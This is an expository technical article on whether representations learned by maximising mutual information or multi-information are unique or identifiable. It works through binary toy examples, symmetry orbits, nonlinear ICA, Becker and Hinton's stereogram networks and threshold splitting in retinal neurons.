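# Identifiability and uniqueness of representations learned by maximising dependence objectives

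## What dependence objectives reward, and what it means for a representation to be identifiable

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as photographs or sound, into a short list of numbers that other programs can use. A function called an *encoder* computes these numbers, which are called *features*. Usually nobody specifies what the features should represent. Training adjusts the encoder to make a score, the *objective*, as high as possible. One large family of methods uses *dependence objectives*, which increase with the statistical dependence between chosen variables, at least some of which are features.

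Two encoders trained on the same data with the same dependence objective may learn different features. Even if they learn the same features, those features may not match the *latent factors*, the unobserved variables that generated the data, such as the object in a photograph, its position and the lighting. Statisticians use the term *identifiability* for both issues.

### Measuring dependence in bits

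The *entropy* of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has none. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

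Suppose two bits are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. If they are independent, the pair has 2 bits of entropy and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If they agree three times out of four, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. If the second always copies the first, only 00 and 11 occur, so the pair has 1 bit of entropy and the mutual information is 1 bit, the most that two bits can have. One other arrangement also reaches this maximum, with the second bit always the opposite of the first, so that only 01 and 10 occur. Maximizing mutual information therefore has more than one solution even for two bits, and *Maximizing Multi-Information* opens with this pair of optima.

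Merkh and Montúfar (2019) point out in *Factorized Mutual Information Maximization* that high dependence requires variables that vary a lot but can still be predicted from the other variables. A bit stuck at 0 would be perfectly predictable but would score zero, because its entropy H(X) would be zero.

The usual generalisation of mutual information to more than two variables is *multi-information*, or total correlation. It is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It measures how far the variables are from independence and is zero exactly when they are independent. For two variables it equals the mutual information. Four bits that are all copies of one fair coin have a multi-information of 4 − 1 = 3 bits.

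### Dependence between what and what

An objective can reward dependence among the features of one representation, so that each feature helps to predict the rest. It can also reward dependence between the features of two *views*, which are related observations of the same thing, such as two crops of an image or two nearby video frames. Finally, it can reward dependence between the features and the input, so that the features keep as much information about the input as possible. Linsker proposed this last principle, called InfoMax, in 1988.

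The three are easy to confuse because any of them may be described in a paper as "maximising mutual information". They can favour different features, as a toy example shows. Suppose an image consists of three independent fair bits, a, b and c. One view contains a and c, the other contains b and c, and each view's encoder can output only one bit. If the encoders output a and b, the two features together carry 2 bits of information about the image, the most that two binary features can carry, but their mutual information is zero, the minimum for the two-view objective. If both encoders output c, the features share 1 bit, the maximum for the two-view objective, but together they carry only 1 bit about the image.

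*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the mutual information between the features of two views is never more than the information those features jointly carry about the whole input. The two-view objective is therefore a lower bound on the InfoMax objective. This bound relates the values of the two objectives but gives little information about which encoders attain them.

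Maximising dependence between features and input can require minimising dependence among the features. If Z denotes the features and X the input, then I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X). In a network without noise, H(Z|X) does not depend on the weights, so maximising I(X;Z) is equivalent to maximising H(Z). This joint entropy equals the sum of the separate entropies minus the multi-information, which measures dependence among the features. If each output unit squashes its signal so that its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every separate entropy is at its maximum, and H(Z) can increase only if the multi-information decreases. *Learning Structures for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states as a theorem that, under these conditions, maximising information about the input is the same as minimising dependence among the features. *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution*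 (1995) had already used this effect to separate statistically independent signals, by training a network of nonlinear units for maximum information transfer.

Merkh and Montúfar list the optima for four binary variables X₁, X₂, Y₁ and Y₂ under two objectives. The multi-information of all four bits has 8 optima, each putting half the probability on one string and half on its complement, such as 0000 and 1111, or 0001 and 1110. The mutual information between the pairs (X₁,X₂) and (Y₁,Y₂) has 24 optima, each spread evenly over four strings. No distribution maximises both objectives, because every optimum for multi-information gives only 1 bit of mutual information between the pairs, and the maximum is 2.

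The choice of dependence measure can change which solutions are optimal, even when the variables are the same and there are no views or inputs. Abdallah and Plumbley (2010), in *A measure of statistical complexity based on predictive information*, compare multi-information with their own measure, *binding information*, which is the joint entropy minus the sum of each variable's entropy conditional on all the others. For N binary variables, both measures have a maximum of N − 1 bits. Multi-information reaches it when every variable copies or negates a single fair coin flip. Binding information reaches it under parity, where all strings with an even number of ones are equally likely (or all strings with an odd number). Under parity, any N − 1 of the variables are independent, and the dependence appears only in the full set. Each solution scores 1 bit on the other measure. A theorem about the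 optima of one dependence objective therefore needs a new proof before it can be applied to another.

### Identifiable up to a class of transformations

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2.

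Strict identifiability of this sort is too strong a requirement for a representation. Some solutions differ only by convention. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of RGB and HSV, two coordinate systems that describe the same latent factor, colour. Theorems therefore specify a class of transformations and ignore differences within it. A representation is *identifiable up to* a class if every optimum of the objective equals the latent factors after some transformation in that class. A smaller class makes the result stronger.

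The example in the table is an image with two latent factors, position p and brightness b, both centred on zero and scaled to unit variance. Each class contains the one above it, with reflections counted as rotations.

| Identifiable up to | What the features might be | What a user can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| relabelling or sign change | −b, p | each feature is one factor |
| rotation | 0.6p + 0.8b, −0.8p + 0.6b | distances between inputs match distances between their factors |
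| affine map | 2p + b + 3, p − b | a linear formula recovers each factor |
| any invertible map | p + b³, b | the features determine the factors |

Nothing can normally remove the ambiguity in the first row. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, note that there is no reasonable way to specify an order for latent variables, or to decide whether an object's horizontal position should run left to right or right to left. The last row guarantees very little. If the image determines its factors and the factors determine the image, the raw pixels already satisfy it. Mutual information does not change when an invertible function re-encodes the features, which becomes important for contrastive learning. Between these extremes, the distinction that matters in practice is between relabelling and rotation. Rotating a representation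 loses no information, and a linear classifier trained on the result can do as well as before, but individual features need not correspond to individual factors. The affine case is commonly called *linear identifiability*.

*Whitening* forces features to have zero mean, unit variance and no linear correlation. It connects the middle rows because, if the latent factors are also white, the only affine maps that take them to white features are rotations and reflections.

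The literature often uses a class in which the learned features match the factors up to relabelling and a separate invertible distortion of each. This class does not fit into the order above, because its features keep the factors separate, which rotated features do not, but need not be linear in the factors. Independent variables remain independent when an invertible function is applied to each one separately, such as replacing p with p³, so methods that rely on independence can at best recover the factors up to these changes. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) treats this level of recovery as the proper target when the mixing is nonlinear.

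### Symmetries and orbits

A *symmetry* of an objective is a transformation of solutions that leaves every solution's score unchanged. The *orbit* of a solution is the set of solutions that the symmetries map it to. All members of an orbit have the same score, so if one is optimal, they all are, provided the encoder is flexible enough to produce them.

In the two-bit example, negating the second bit is a symmetry of mutual information. It turns the optimum 00/11 into the optimum 01/10, and the two form one orbit. The negation changes both optima but not the objective, which is called *symmetry breaking*. Swapping the two bits is also a symmetry, but neither optimum breaks it, because 00 and 11 stay the same and 01 and 10, which are equally likely, trade places. Features whose joint distribution stays the same under every permutation are *exchangeable*.

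An optimum of multi-information over four bits need not be exchangeable. One of the eight optima is 0001/1110, in which the fourth bit is the odd one out, even though the objective is symmetric in all four bits. Merkh and Montúfar write that the optima of a measure that is symmetric under exchange of indices should display the same degree of symmetry. This is true of the set of optima as a whole, which must also contain the solutions with the first, second or third bit as the odd one out, but not of every optimum in the set.

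The number of orbits the optima form depends on which transformations we count. Under permutations alone, the eight optima form three orbits: one solution in which all bits are equal, four in which one bit differs from the other three, and three in which the bits split two and two. If we also count negations of single bits, all eight belong to one orbit.

The 24 optima for mutual information between pairs, by contrast, form two orbits under negating bits, swapping the bits within a pair and exchanging the two pairs. In 8 of them, each Y bit copies or negates one X bit. In the other 16, one of the Y bits records whether the two X bits agree. The same Y bit can therefore copy an X bit in one training run and record whether the X bits agree in another, even though both runs reach the maximum score. The two orbits merge only under a larger set of transformations that allows any relabelling of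 a pair's four states.

An objective with symmetries can be expected to have many optima, which is not a serious problem in itself. What matters is whether they form one orbit or several. If they form one, any two optimal encoders differ by a symmetry that a user can describe in advance and, given both sets of features, undo. With several orbits, optimal encoders may differ in ways that no symmetry accounts for. In *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, Han, Matthes and Shen (2026) use an objective that does not change when either view's features rotate, so every rotation of an optimum is also an optimum. They note that this invariance does not put all optima in a single orbit; that requires further assumptions about the latent factors.

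### Unique, identifiable, interpretable

*Uniqueness* means that all optima match one another up to a stated class of transformations. Identifiability, as defined above, means that they also match the latent factors. Nelson and colleagues call these properties statistical and structural identifiability, respectively. *Interpretability* means that individual features are meaningful to a person, which no theorem about optima establishes.

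Suppose that one view of a street scene consists of two independent measurements, brightness B and loudness L, each with mean zero and unit variance. The other view is a meter reading equal to 0.6B − 0.8L. A linear encoder computes one feature of unit variance from B and L, and training maximises its correlation with the meter reading. The best feature is 0.6B − 0.8L, which is unique up to sign, so repeated training runs would all find it. Yet this feature has no common name and is neither of the two factors in the scene. If an analyst defined the meter's quantity as the latent factor, the feature would count as identified but would be no easier to understand. Claims of identifiability always depend on an assumed account of how the data arose.

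Hyvärinen and colleagues similarly concede that people often find the components learned by deep networks hard to interpret, even where theory guarantees that they are identifiable, because the functions that compute them are hard to understand or visualise. They think these features are more likely to be useful in later applications, for instance as biomarkers in medicine, but grant that the evidence for this is not yet conclusive.

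### Independent factors behind a nonlinear mixture

The oldest approach to recovering latent factors assumes that they are independent, and it largely works for linear mixtures. Independent Gaussian factors of equal variance cannot be recovered this way, because any rotation of them has the same distribution. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) therefore assumes that at most one factor is Gaussian. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian directions in the data are the factors, and ICA recovers them up to order, sign and scale.

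The guarantee disappears for a general nonlinear mixture. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For two observed variables, x₁ and x₂, the construction keeps x₁ as the first component. The second is the rank of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁, that is, the probability that X₂ falls below x₂ given X₁ = x₁. This rank is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. The construction also works if one first replaces x₁ with almost any smooth mixture of x₁ and x₂, so almost any such mixture can pass for an independent component. Gresele and colleagues add that it yields independent components even when the true factors were dependent. They also describe a second family of false solutions, made by transforming each true factor into a Gaussian, rotating the set by any angle, and reversing the transformations.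 The result has the same distribution as the true factors, but for most angles it mixes them.

Independence alone therefore cannot identify the factors, and every positive result needs a further constraint. For time series, the components must be independent across time lags as well as at each moment, which adds many constraints. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) assumes an observed auxiliary variable, such as a class label or an experimental condition, that changes the distribution of the factors in sufficiently diverse ways. The factors are then identifiable up to relabelling and a separate distortion of each. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves identifiability up to the same ambiguities without an auxiliary variable, through assumptions on the mixing function alone. A second view of the same factors can also provide the further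 constraint.

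## Discrete features rewarded for predicting one another

Suppose an encoder has n output features, each with N possible values, and is trained to maximise their multi-information. This objective rewards the features only for predicting one another, not for describing the input. Ay and Knauf found all of its solutions in *Maximizing Multi-Information*, and Merkh and Montúfar restate the result for features that all have the same number of values. The maximum is (n − 1) log N, and exactly (N!)ⁿ⁻¹ distributions reach it. Each one is uniform over N strings of feature values, and any two of these strings differ in every position.

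### Why the optima have this form

Several features together are at least as uncertain as any one of them, so the joint entropy is no smaller than the entropy of the last feature, H(Xₙ). Subtracting the joint entropy from the sum of all n separate entropies therefore leaves at most the sum of the first n − 1:

I(X₁,…,Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ₋₁) ≤ (n − 1) log N

To reach this bound, each of the first n − 1 features must take its N values equally often. The last feature must also determine all the others, because only then does the joint entropy fall to H(Xₙ). The choice of last feature was arbitrary, so the same argument shows that every feature is uniform and determines all the rest. Two different strings therefore cannot share a value in any position. Since each position has N equally likely values, exactly N strings occur, each with probability 1/N.

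With n features of N values each, every optimum makes each of the first n − 1 features a one-to-one function of the last. There are N! such functions, so there are (N!)ⁿ⁻¹ optima. Three features with three values each have 6 × 6 = 36 optima. One puts a third of the probability on each of 000, 111 and 222, and another does the same with 012, 120 and 201. For ten features with ten values each, there are about 10⁵⁹ optima.

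The main theorem of *Maximizing Multi-Information* is that distributions in which features interact only in pairs come arbitrarily close to every optimum. Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network with pairwise connections between units, can therefore approximate any of these solutions, and the objective does not favour one over another.

### Asymmetric solutions for three bits

Three binary features have (2!)² = 4 optima, each of which puts half the probability on one string and half on the other:

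- 000 and 111
- 001 and 110
- 010 and 101
- 100 and 011

In each case the separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 1 bit, so the multi-information is 2 bits. Only 000/111 is exchangeable, because in each of the others one bit always differs from the other two.

With three or more features, exactly one optimum is exchangeable, whatever the number of values. To prove this, suppose that an exchangeable optimum includes a string with different values in positions i and j. Because the distribution is exchangeable, the string with those two values swapped must also occur. The two strings agree in every other position, and with three or more features there is at least one such position. This contradicts the rule that any two strings of an optimum differ in every position. Every string must therefore repeat a single value, and the only optimum made of such strings consists of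 00…0, 11…1 and so on through all N values. Permuting the features leaves this optimum unchanged, so it is exchangeable.

The proof requires at least three features. With two features, both optima are exchangeable if the features are bits, and four of the six are exchangeable if the features take three values. With ten bits, 511 of the 512 optima are not exchangeable, even though the objective treats all ten bits alike.

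This asymmetry is largely a matter of how the values are named. *Recoding* a feature means permuting the names of its values, such as negating a bit, and it leaves the multi-information unchanged. Negating the third bit turns 001/110 into 000/111. In any optimum, each feature is a one-to-one function of the last feature, and undoing these functions makes all the features equal. Any optimum can therefore be recoded into any other, so all (N!)ⁿ⁻¹ of them form a single orbit. For three bits there are eight combinations of negations, but negating all three bits at once leaves each optimum unchanged, so the orbit has four members.

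For example, three lamps might always switch on and off together. If a technician records "on" as 1 for the first two lamps and as 0 for the third, the log contains only 110 and 001. The third lamp looks different because of the notation. The numbering of clusters in a cluster analysis is arbitrary in the same way.

Merkh and Montúfar expect optima to share the symmetry of the objective. This thus holds for every optimum if recoding also counts as a symmetry, because after any permutation of the features, some recoding restores the original distribution. For example, swapping the first and third bits of 001/110 gives 100/011, and negating those two bits gives 001/110 again. In other settings, symmetry breaking can be more than a difference in coding. When neurons jointly maximise information about one signal, for example, it appears as noise decreases.

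### Averaging the optima

Pooling the outputs of different training runs can restore symmetry, but it weakens the dependence between the bits. Suppose that repeated runs reach 001/110, 010/101 and 100/011 equally often. The pooled distribution is exchangeable and uniform over the six strings other than 000 and 111. Each bit is still 1 half of the time, so the separate entropies still add up to 3 bits. But the joint entropy rises from 1 bit to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits, so the multi-information falls from 2 bits to 3 − log₂ 6 ≈ 0.415 bits. If the pool also includes 000/111 in equal proportion, all eight strings are equally likely and the three bits are independent.

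| Optima mixed in equal parts | Strings that occur | Joint entropy (bits) | Multi-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| two | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| the three non-exchangeable ones | 6 | 2.585 | 0.415 |
| all four | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The loss equals the uncertainty about which optimum produced a given string. If the optima are mixed in proportions w, the mixture has a multi-information of 2 − H(w) bits. Unequal proportions lose less than equal ones, but any mixture of two or more optima loses something. An analyst who knew which run produced each string could group the strings by run and find the full 2 bits in each group. An average over runs is therefore a poor guide to what any one run has learned, and it can show no dependence even when every run has reached the maximum.

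### Many encoders for one distribution

So far, the optima have been distributions over feature values. An encoder must produce such a distribution from an input, which introduces a more serious kind of non-uniqueness.

Suppose the input is an object that is red or blue, round or square, and large or small, with all eight combinations equally likely. An encoder computes three binary features from this input. To reach the maximum of 2 bits, the first feature must be 1 for exactly four of the eight combinations, which can be chosen in 70 ways. Each of the other two features must then copy or negate the first, which gives four possibilities, so 70 × 4 = 280 of the roughly 16.8 million encoders are optimal.

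All 280 have three features that carry the same bit, and any division of the eight states into two groups of four serves equally well as that bit. It can be colour, shape or size. It can also be whether the object is either red and round or blue and square, or whether it has at least two of the properties red, round and large. Some of the possible divisions have no short description.

This ambiguity remains even if encoders that differ only by recoding are treated as equivalent. There are 35 ways to divide eight states into two unnamed groups of four, and each accounts for eight of the 280 encoders, one for every combination of negations. The encoders therefore form 35 orbits under recoding. Colour, shape and size account for three orbits, or 24 encoders. If training were equally likely to produce each optimal encoder, two runs with perfect scores would find the same division with probability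 1/35. A feature from one run would share about 0.19 bits with a feature from the other with probability 16/35, and no information with probability 18/35.

An encoder that outputs colour, shape and size describes the input completely but scores zero, because these features are independent. Every optimal encoder discards 2 of the 3 bits in the input.

Renaming the eight input states can turn any of the 35 divisions into any other, and it also leaves the score unchanged because the states are equally likely. But renaming doesn't help a user, because it acts on the inputs, and no operation on a feature that encodes colour will make it encode shape.

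Unequal probabilities can reduce the number of optimal solutions. If one input state occurs half of the time, the only balanced feature is the one that separates that state from the others, so every optimal encoder must compute it. The solution is then unique up to recoding, but only because of how often the state occurs, whether the state is a meaningful category or a camera fault.

### Rewarding only some of the dependence

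Estimating multi-information directly is difficult because the joint distribution of n features with N values each has Nⁿ entries, about a million for 20 bits. The joint distribution of each of the 190 pairs of bits has only four. Merkh and Montúfar therefore study objectives that average the dependence within pairs or other small groups of features.

They prove that such an average has exactly the same optima as the full multi-information if the groups connect all the features, and additional optima if they do not. The groups connect the features if they cover all of them and can be ordered so that each group after the first overlaps an earlier one. A chain of n − 1 pairs is enough. For three bits, suppose the objective includes the pairs (X₁,X₂) and (X₂,X₃) but omits (X₁,X₃). At the maximum, X₂ copies or negates X₁, and X₃ copies or negates X₂, so X₃ also copies or negates X₁, even though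 the objective does not reward this directly. If the objective included only (X₁,X₂), X₃ would be unconstrained.

Their motivation came from robotics. Rewarding mutual information between a robot's successive sensor readings encourages movements that are varied but predictable. In earlier work, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay had used a simplified reward of this kind to encourage more robust walking in a many-legged robot. They paired each sensor's present reading, Xᵢ, only with its own next reading, Yᵢ, and averaged the mutual information over these pairs. The pairs do not overlap, so they do not connect the features.

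With two binary sensors, the average reaches its maximum of 1 bit whenever each sensor's next reading copies or negates its present one. This does not determine how the two sensors relate to each other. If both readings simply persist, the sensors can agree with any frequency from 0% to 100%. The optima form four line segments, one for each choice of copying or negating, and the ends of the segments are the eight optima of multi-information for all four bits. Recoding can swap agreement and disagreement, which turns 70% agreement into 30%, but it cannot turn 70% into 80%, so the optima fall into infinitely many orbits.

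Merkh and Montúfar show that, for n matched pairs of features with N values each, the optima form (N!)ⁿ separate pieces of dimension Nⁿ − 1 − n(N − 1). Three pairs of binary features, for example, give eight four-dimensional pieces. The objective therefore leaves much more freedom as pairs are added.

The midpoints of the four segments, where the two sensors are independent, also maximise the mutual information between the complete present reading (X₁,X₂) and the complete next reading (Y₁,Y₂). That objective has 24 optima, one for each of the 4! one-to-one maps from the four present states to the four next states. Four of them also maximise the average that matches X₁ with Y₁ and X₂ with Y₂, another four maximise the average that matches X₁ with Y₂ and X₂ with Y₁, and the remaining 16 maximise neither. Merkh and Montúfar regard the matched objective as more structured because it favours solutions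 in which each sensor is predictable from its own past. For two three-bit vectors, the mutual information between the vectors has 8! = 40,320 optima, of which only eight also maximise the average for any given matching.

A continuum can also arise within a single pair if one feature has a spare value. In *Maximizing Multi-Information*, Ay and Knauf give the case of a binary feature X and a three-valued feature Y. The maximum score is 1 bit, and reaching it requires only that X is a fair bit and that Y determines it. Suppose Y = 0 stands for X = 0, Y = 1 stands for X = 1, and Y = 2 never occurs. Probability can move gradually from Y = 1 to Y = 2, with both values standing for X = 1, and the score stays at 1 bit. Once Y = 1 is empty, the probability on Y = 0 can move to it in the same way, so that Y = 1 now stands for X = 0. The probability on Y = 2 can then move to Y = 0, which now stands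 for X = 1. This reverses the original roles of Y = 0 and Y = 1. The full set of optima forms a hexagon, whose six corners are the solutions that leave one value of Y unused.

### Two networks with separate inputs

In the eight-state example, every feature was a function of the whole input, so the features could agree on any part of it. They have fewer things to agree on if each depends on a different input. In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton trained small networks, called modules, on separate but related inputs and rewarded them for producing outputs that agree. The inputs could come from vision and touch, from successive views of a rotating object, or from neighbouring parts of one image. The method assumes that these inputs have common causes in the world, and it does not need a person to supply the correct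 outputs.

The test used random-dot stereograms, pairs of images in which each dot on the left reappears on the right with a small sideways shift. This shift, called the *disparity*, depends on the depth of the surface in the images. One module received a patch of the left image and the corresponding patch of the right image, and a second module received the neighbouring patches.

Simply penalising differences between the two outputs does not work. As Becker and Hinton explain in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, the modules usually settle on the same constant output, which agrees perfectly and carries no information. *Discovering High Order Features with Mean Field Modules* describes the same failure in an earlier binary version, where both modules were always "on". The outputs must agree closely relative to how much they vary. For outputs a and b,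 with V for variance, a suitable objective is

I = ½ log [V(a + b) / V(a − b)]

If a and b are each the same Gaussian signal plus independent Gaussian noise, I equals the mutual information between the signal and the average of a and b.

With this objective, the modules learned to represent depth, although nothing in their design referred to a third dimension. Becker and Hinton attribute this to disparity being the only property that stayed coherent across the images. They also trained a larger network to predict the depth at one patch from the two patches on each side. On smoothly curved surfaces, it learned to weight the four neighbours by −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131. The ideal weights for noise-free depths are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167.

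Separate inputs can greatly restrict the solution, as in the earlier example of three fair bits, where one view contains a and c and the other contains b and c. If both networks received all three bits, their binary features could reach the maximum of 1 bit on any of the 35 balanced divisions. With separate views, the second output cannot depend on a, and neither can the first, because at the maximum it copies or negates the second. By the same reasoning, neither output can depend on b. Both features must therefore equal c or its negation, which leaves only one of the 35 divisions.

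Urbanczik's *Learning Curves for Mutual Information Maximization* proves a general version of this result. Suppose that two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each determine a class, that this class is always the same for both, and that the inputs are independent given the class. The shared class is then a latent factor in the sense of an identifiability theorem. If the outputs of two networks retain all the mutual information between the inputs, each output determines the class. If each network also has exactly as many output values as there are classes, its output is the class up to relabelling.

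The proof uses the fact that the second network's output retains all the information X₂ has about X₁. Once that output is known, the class of X₂ adds no information about X₁, so the two are independent given the output. But X₁ determines the class of X₂ exactly, and both statements can hold only if the output also determines that class. Exchanging the two networks gives the same conclusion for the first network's output.

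An analyst rarely knows the number of classes in advance, and so may give a network too many output values. Urbanczik notes that the network can then divide a true class into arbitrary parts without losing any mutual information. For example, if the shared class is the bit c and the first network has three output values, it might use one for c = 0 and choose between the other two for c = 1 according to its private bit a. Merging those two would recover c, but the objective does not determine which values to merge.

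With too few output values, the networks can encode only part of what their inputs share. If the inputs share two independent fair bits, c and d, and each network has one binary output, both networks can encode c, d, or whether c and d match. All three options give the maximum mutual information of 1 bit, so some of the arbitrariness of the eight-state example returns.

Something similar happens when the shared variable is continuous. A small online reproduction of the stereogram experiment, cybertronai's *Random-dot stereograms (Imax)*, gave the two modules independent random dots, so that their inputs shared only disparity. In five runs with different random seeds, the modules' outputs agreed closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94. The outputs mainly followed the signed disparity in three runs, its size regardless of direction in one, and a mixture of the two in another. The modules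 therefore found the shared variable each time, but not always the same function of it. When cybertronai let the two inputs share dots near their common boundary, the modules could agree by using those dots, without extracting disparity.

Becker met the same difficulty with successive inputs in *Learning to categorize objects using temporal coherence*. A network classified short patterns of six pixels, and training maximised the mutual information between its classifications at neighbouring time steps. The patterns came in blocks of ten, with each block drawn from one of six classes, and members of a class were shifted copies of one another. After training on all the shifts, most output units responded to one or two classes, but some gave mixed responses. With half as many shifts, the network separated the six classes perfectly or nearly so. Becker warns that the network will invariably find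 any simpler property that persists over time. If the classes differ in average brightness, it can separate them by brightness instead of shape. If the position of the pattern changes slowly, it tends to learn a map of positions instead of the classes.

Urbanczik's uniqueness theorem also assumes that the networks maximise the true mutual information, which requires unlimited data. On a small training set, many unrelated pairs of features can agree by chance. Urbanczik (2000, *Statistical mechanics of mutual information maximization*) calculated how much data is needed when both networks are *perceptrons*, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. For binary outputs, thresholds at zero and two inputs of equal dimension, the learned features are no better than chance until the training set has π²/4, or about 2.5, examples per input dimension. Beyond that point the error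 falls, eventually in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

Adjustable thresholds make the problem harder, because the true shared feature may then be unbalanced and carry less than 1 bit. In one case that Urbanczik analyses, the true feature carries 0.63 bits, but perceptrons can reach a full bit on random data with up to 11 examples per dimension. Maximising mutual information on the training set therefore selects features unrelated to the true one. The networks begin to learn the true feature only at 22.3 examples per dimension, where their weights change abruptly to nearly the correct ones. These figures rest on a simplifying assumption from statistical physics. A more refined calculation lowers the figure of 11 by about a quarter, but Urbanczik expects the abrupt changes to remain.

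An extra constraint can reduce the number of training examples needed. With three output values and a shared feature worth 1 bit, Urbanczik required the two networks to give identical outputs on every training example. The networks then recognised the feature well from 10.9 examples per dimension. Without this requirement, unrelated features would have scored higher than the true one on training sets with fewer than 43 examples per dimension.

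## Neurons that jointly maximise information about one signal

Features rewarded for predicting one another score highest when they all copy a single bit. If they are instead rewarded for the information they jointly carry about their input, copying can be wasteful, to a degree that depends on the noise.

### Two threshold units

Suppose two units receive the same signal, such as the brightness of a lamp. Each outputs 1 when the signal exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, without error. With both thresholds at the median, the units always give the same output, and together they carry 1 bit about the signal. If one threshold moves to the one-third point of the signal's distribution and the other to the two-thirds point, the outputs 00, 10 and 11 are equally likely. The units then carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which is the maximum because two thresholds divide the signal into at most three ranges.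 The mutual information between the units falls from 1 bit to about 0.25.

Either unit can have the lower threshold, so there are two optima, and swapping the units turns one into the other. Renaming output values cannot make the units alike, because they divide the signal at different points.

Now let each output flip at random, independently of the other, with probability ε. For any two outputs Y₁ and Y₂ with independent noise, the information about the signal S is

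I(S;Y₁,Y₂) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂) − I(Y₁;Y₂)

As ε approaches one half, each unit's own information shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2ε)², but the overlap, I(Y₁;Y₂), shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2ε)⁴. Information becomes nearly additive, so each unit is most informative at the median, regardless of the other unit.

| Chance of a flip | Best gap between thresholds (share of signals) | Information at the best gap (bits) | Information with both at the median (bits) |
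|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 1.585 | 1 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.896 | 0.742 |
| 20% | 19% | 0.495 | 0.461 |
| 40% | 4% | 0.0570 | 0.0569 |

At 40%, thresholds at the one-third and two-thirds points would yield only 0.0515 bits. Identical units are optimal only in the limit. A small gap of about (1 − 2ε)² between the thresholds always helps a little, because it reduces the overlap in proportion to its size but reduces each unit's own information only in proportion to its square. Röth, Shao and Gjorgjieva (2021), in *Efficient population coding depends on stimulus convergence and source of noise*, likewise found that noise in the output alone never quite merges the thresholds of model neurons with random spiking. Noise added to the signal before it reaches the thresholds does merge them, at a definite noise level. This noise makes information a smooth function of the gap, and since swapping the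 neurons leaves the information unchanged, a very small gap has no first-order benefit.

### Splitting in the salamander retina

Retinal ganglion cells send the eye's signals to the brain as electrical spikes. ON cells fire when the light increases and OFF cells when it decreases. In salamanders, the fast OFF cells come in two types that respond to nearly the same visual feature. "Sensitising" cells have a low threshold and "adapting" cells a high one. In *Critical and maximally informative encoding between neural populations in the retina*, Kastner, Baccus and Sharpee (2014) asked whether maximising joint information could explain why these OFF cells divide in this way and ON cells do not.

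Their model has two neurons. When the visual feature has strength x, each neuron spikes with probability

P(spike | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/ν))

Here μ is the threshold, at which a spike is as likely as not, and ν measures the noise. A large ν makes the curve shallow, so a wide range of signals produces unreliable responses. Kastner and colleagues held the pair's average firing rate fixed, because spikes use energy, and looked for the thresholds that maximise the information the two responses carry about x. They note that without this limit on the rate, the best pair is one ON and one OFF neuron instead of two OFF neurons.

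When both neurons are equally noisy, the solution depends on whether the noise is above or below a critical level, ν_c. Above ν_c, information has one peak, where the thresholds are equal. Below ν_c, this peak splits into two mirror-image peaks, whose threshold differences m = μ₂ − μ₁ have equal size and opposite sign.

Physicists call such a change a *phase transition*. A magnet cooled below its critical temperature must likewise magnetise in one of two opposite directions. In the analogy that Kastner and colleagues draw, noise corresponds to temperature, the threshold difference to magnetisation, and any difference in noise between the neurons, h = ν₂ − ν₁, to an external magnetic field. Near the critical point, with positive constants a, b and c and average noise ν,

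I ≈ I₀ − a(ν − ν_c)m² − bm⁴ + chm

When h = 0, swapping the neurons turns m into −m and leaves I unchanged, so the expansion of I contains only even powers of m. Below ν_c, the m² term increases I as the neurons separate, until the m⁴ term outweighs it. Setting the derivative of I with respect to m to zero gives m = ±√(a(ν_c − ν)/2b), so the gap grows as the square root of ν_c − ν. At ν = ν_c, the same calculation gives m = (ch/4b)^(1/3), so the gap grows as the cube root of h.

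Kastner and colleagues fitted these powers to their numerically computed optima and obtained 0.47 and 0.34, against 0.5 and 0.33 in theory. This agreement is a good check on the calculation but doesn't test the retina, because any smooth objective with the same symmetry and the same kind of split would give these powers. The recorded cells gave 0.39 ± 0.12 and 0.15 ± 0.08. Kastner and colleagues compare these values with measurements on real magnets and fluids, which are about 0.32–0.34 and 0.20–0.22. But the first retinal value is also within one standard deviation of 0.5, and the data came from only seven pairs of cells. Röth and colleagues obtained 0.50 in their own model and see no mechanism in it that would produce the departures seen in physical materials.

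The difference between ON and OFF cells is better evidence. The measured firing rates determine ν_c, so the comparison has no free parameters. On average, both types of fast OFF cell were less noisy than the critical level and ON cells were noisier, which fits with there being two types of OFF cell and one type of ON cell.

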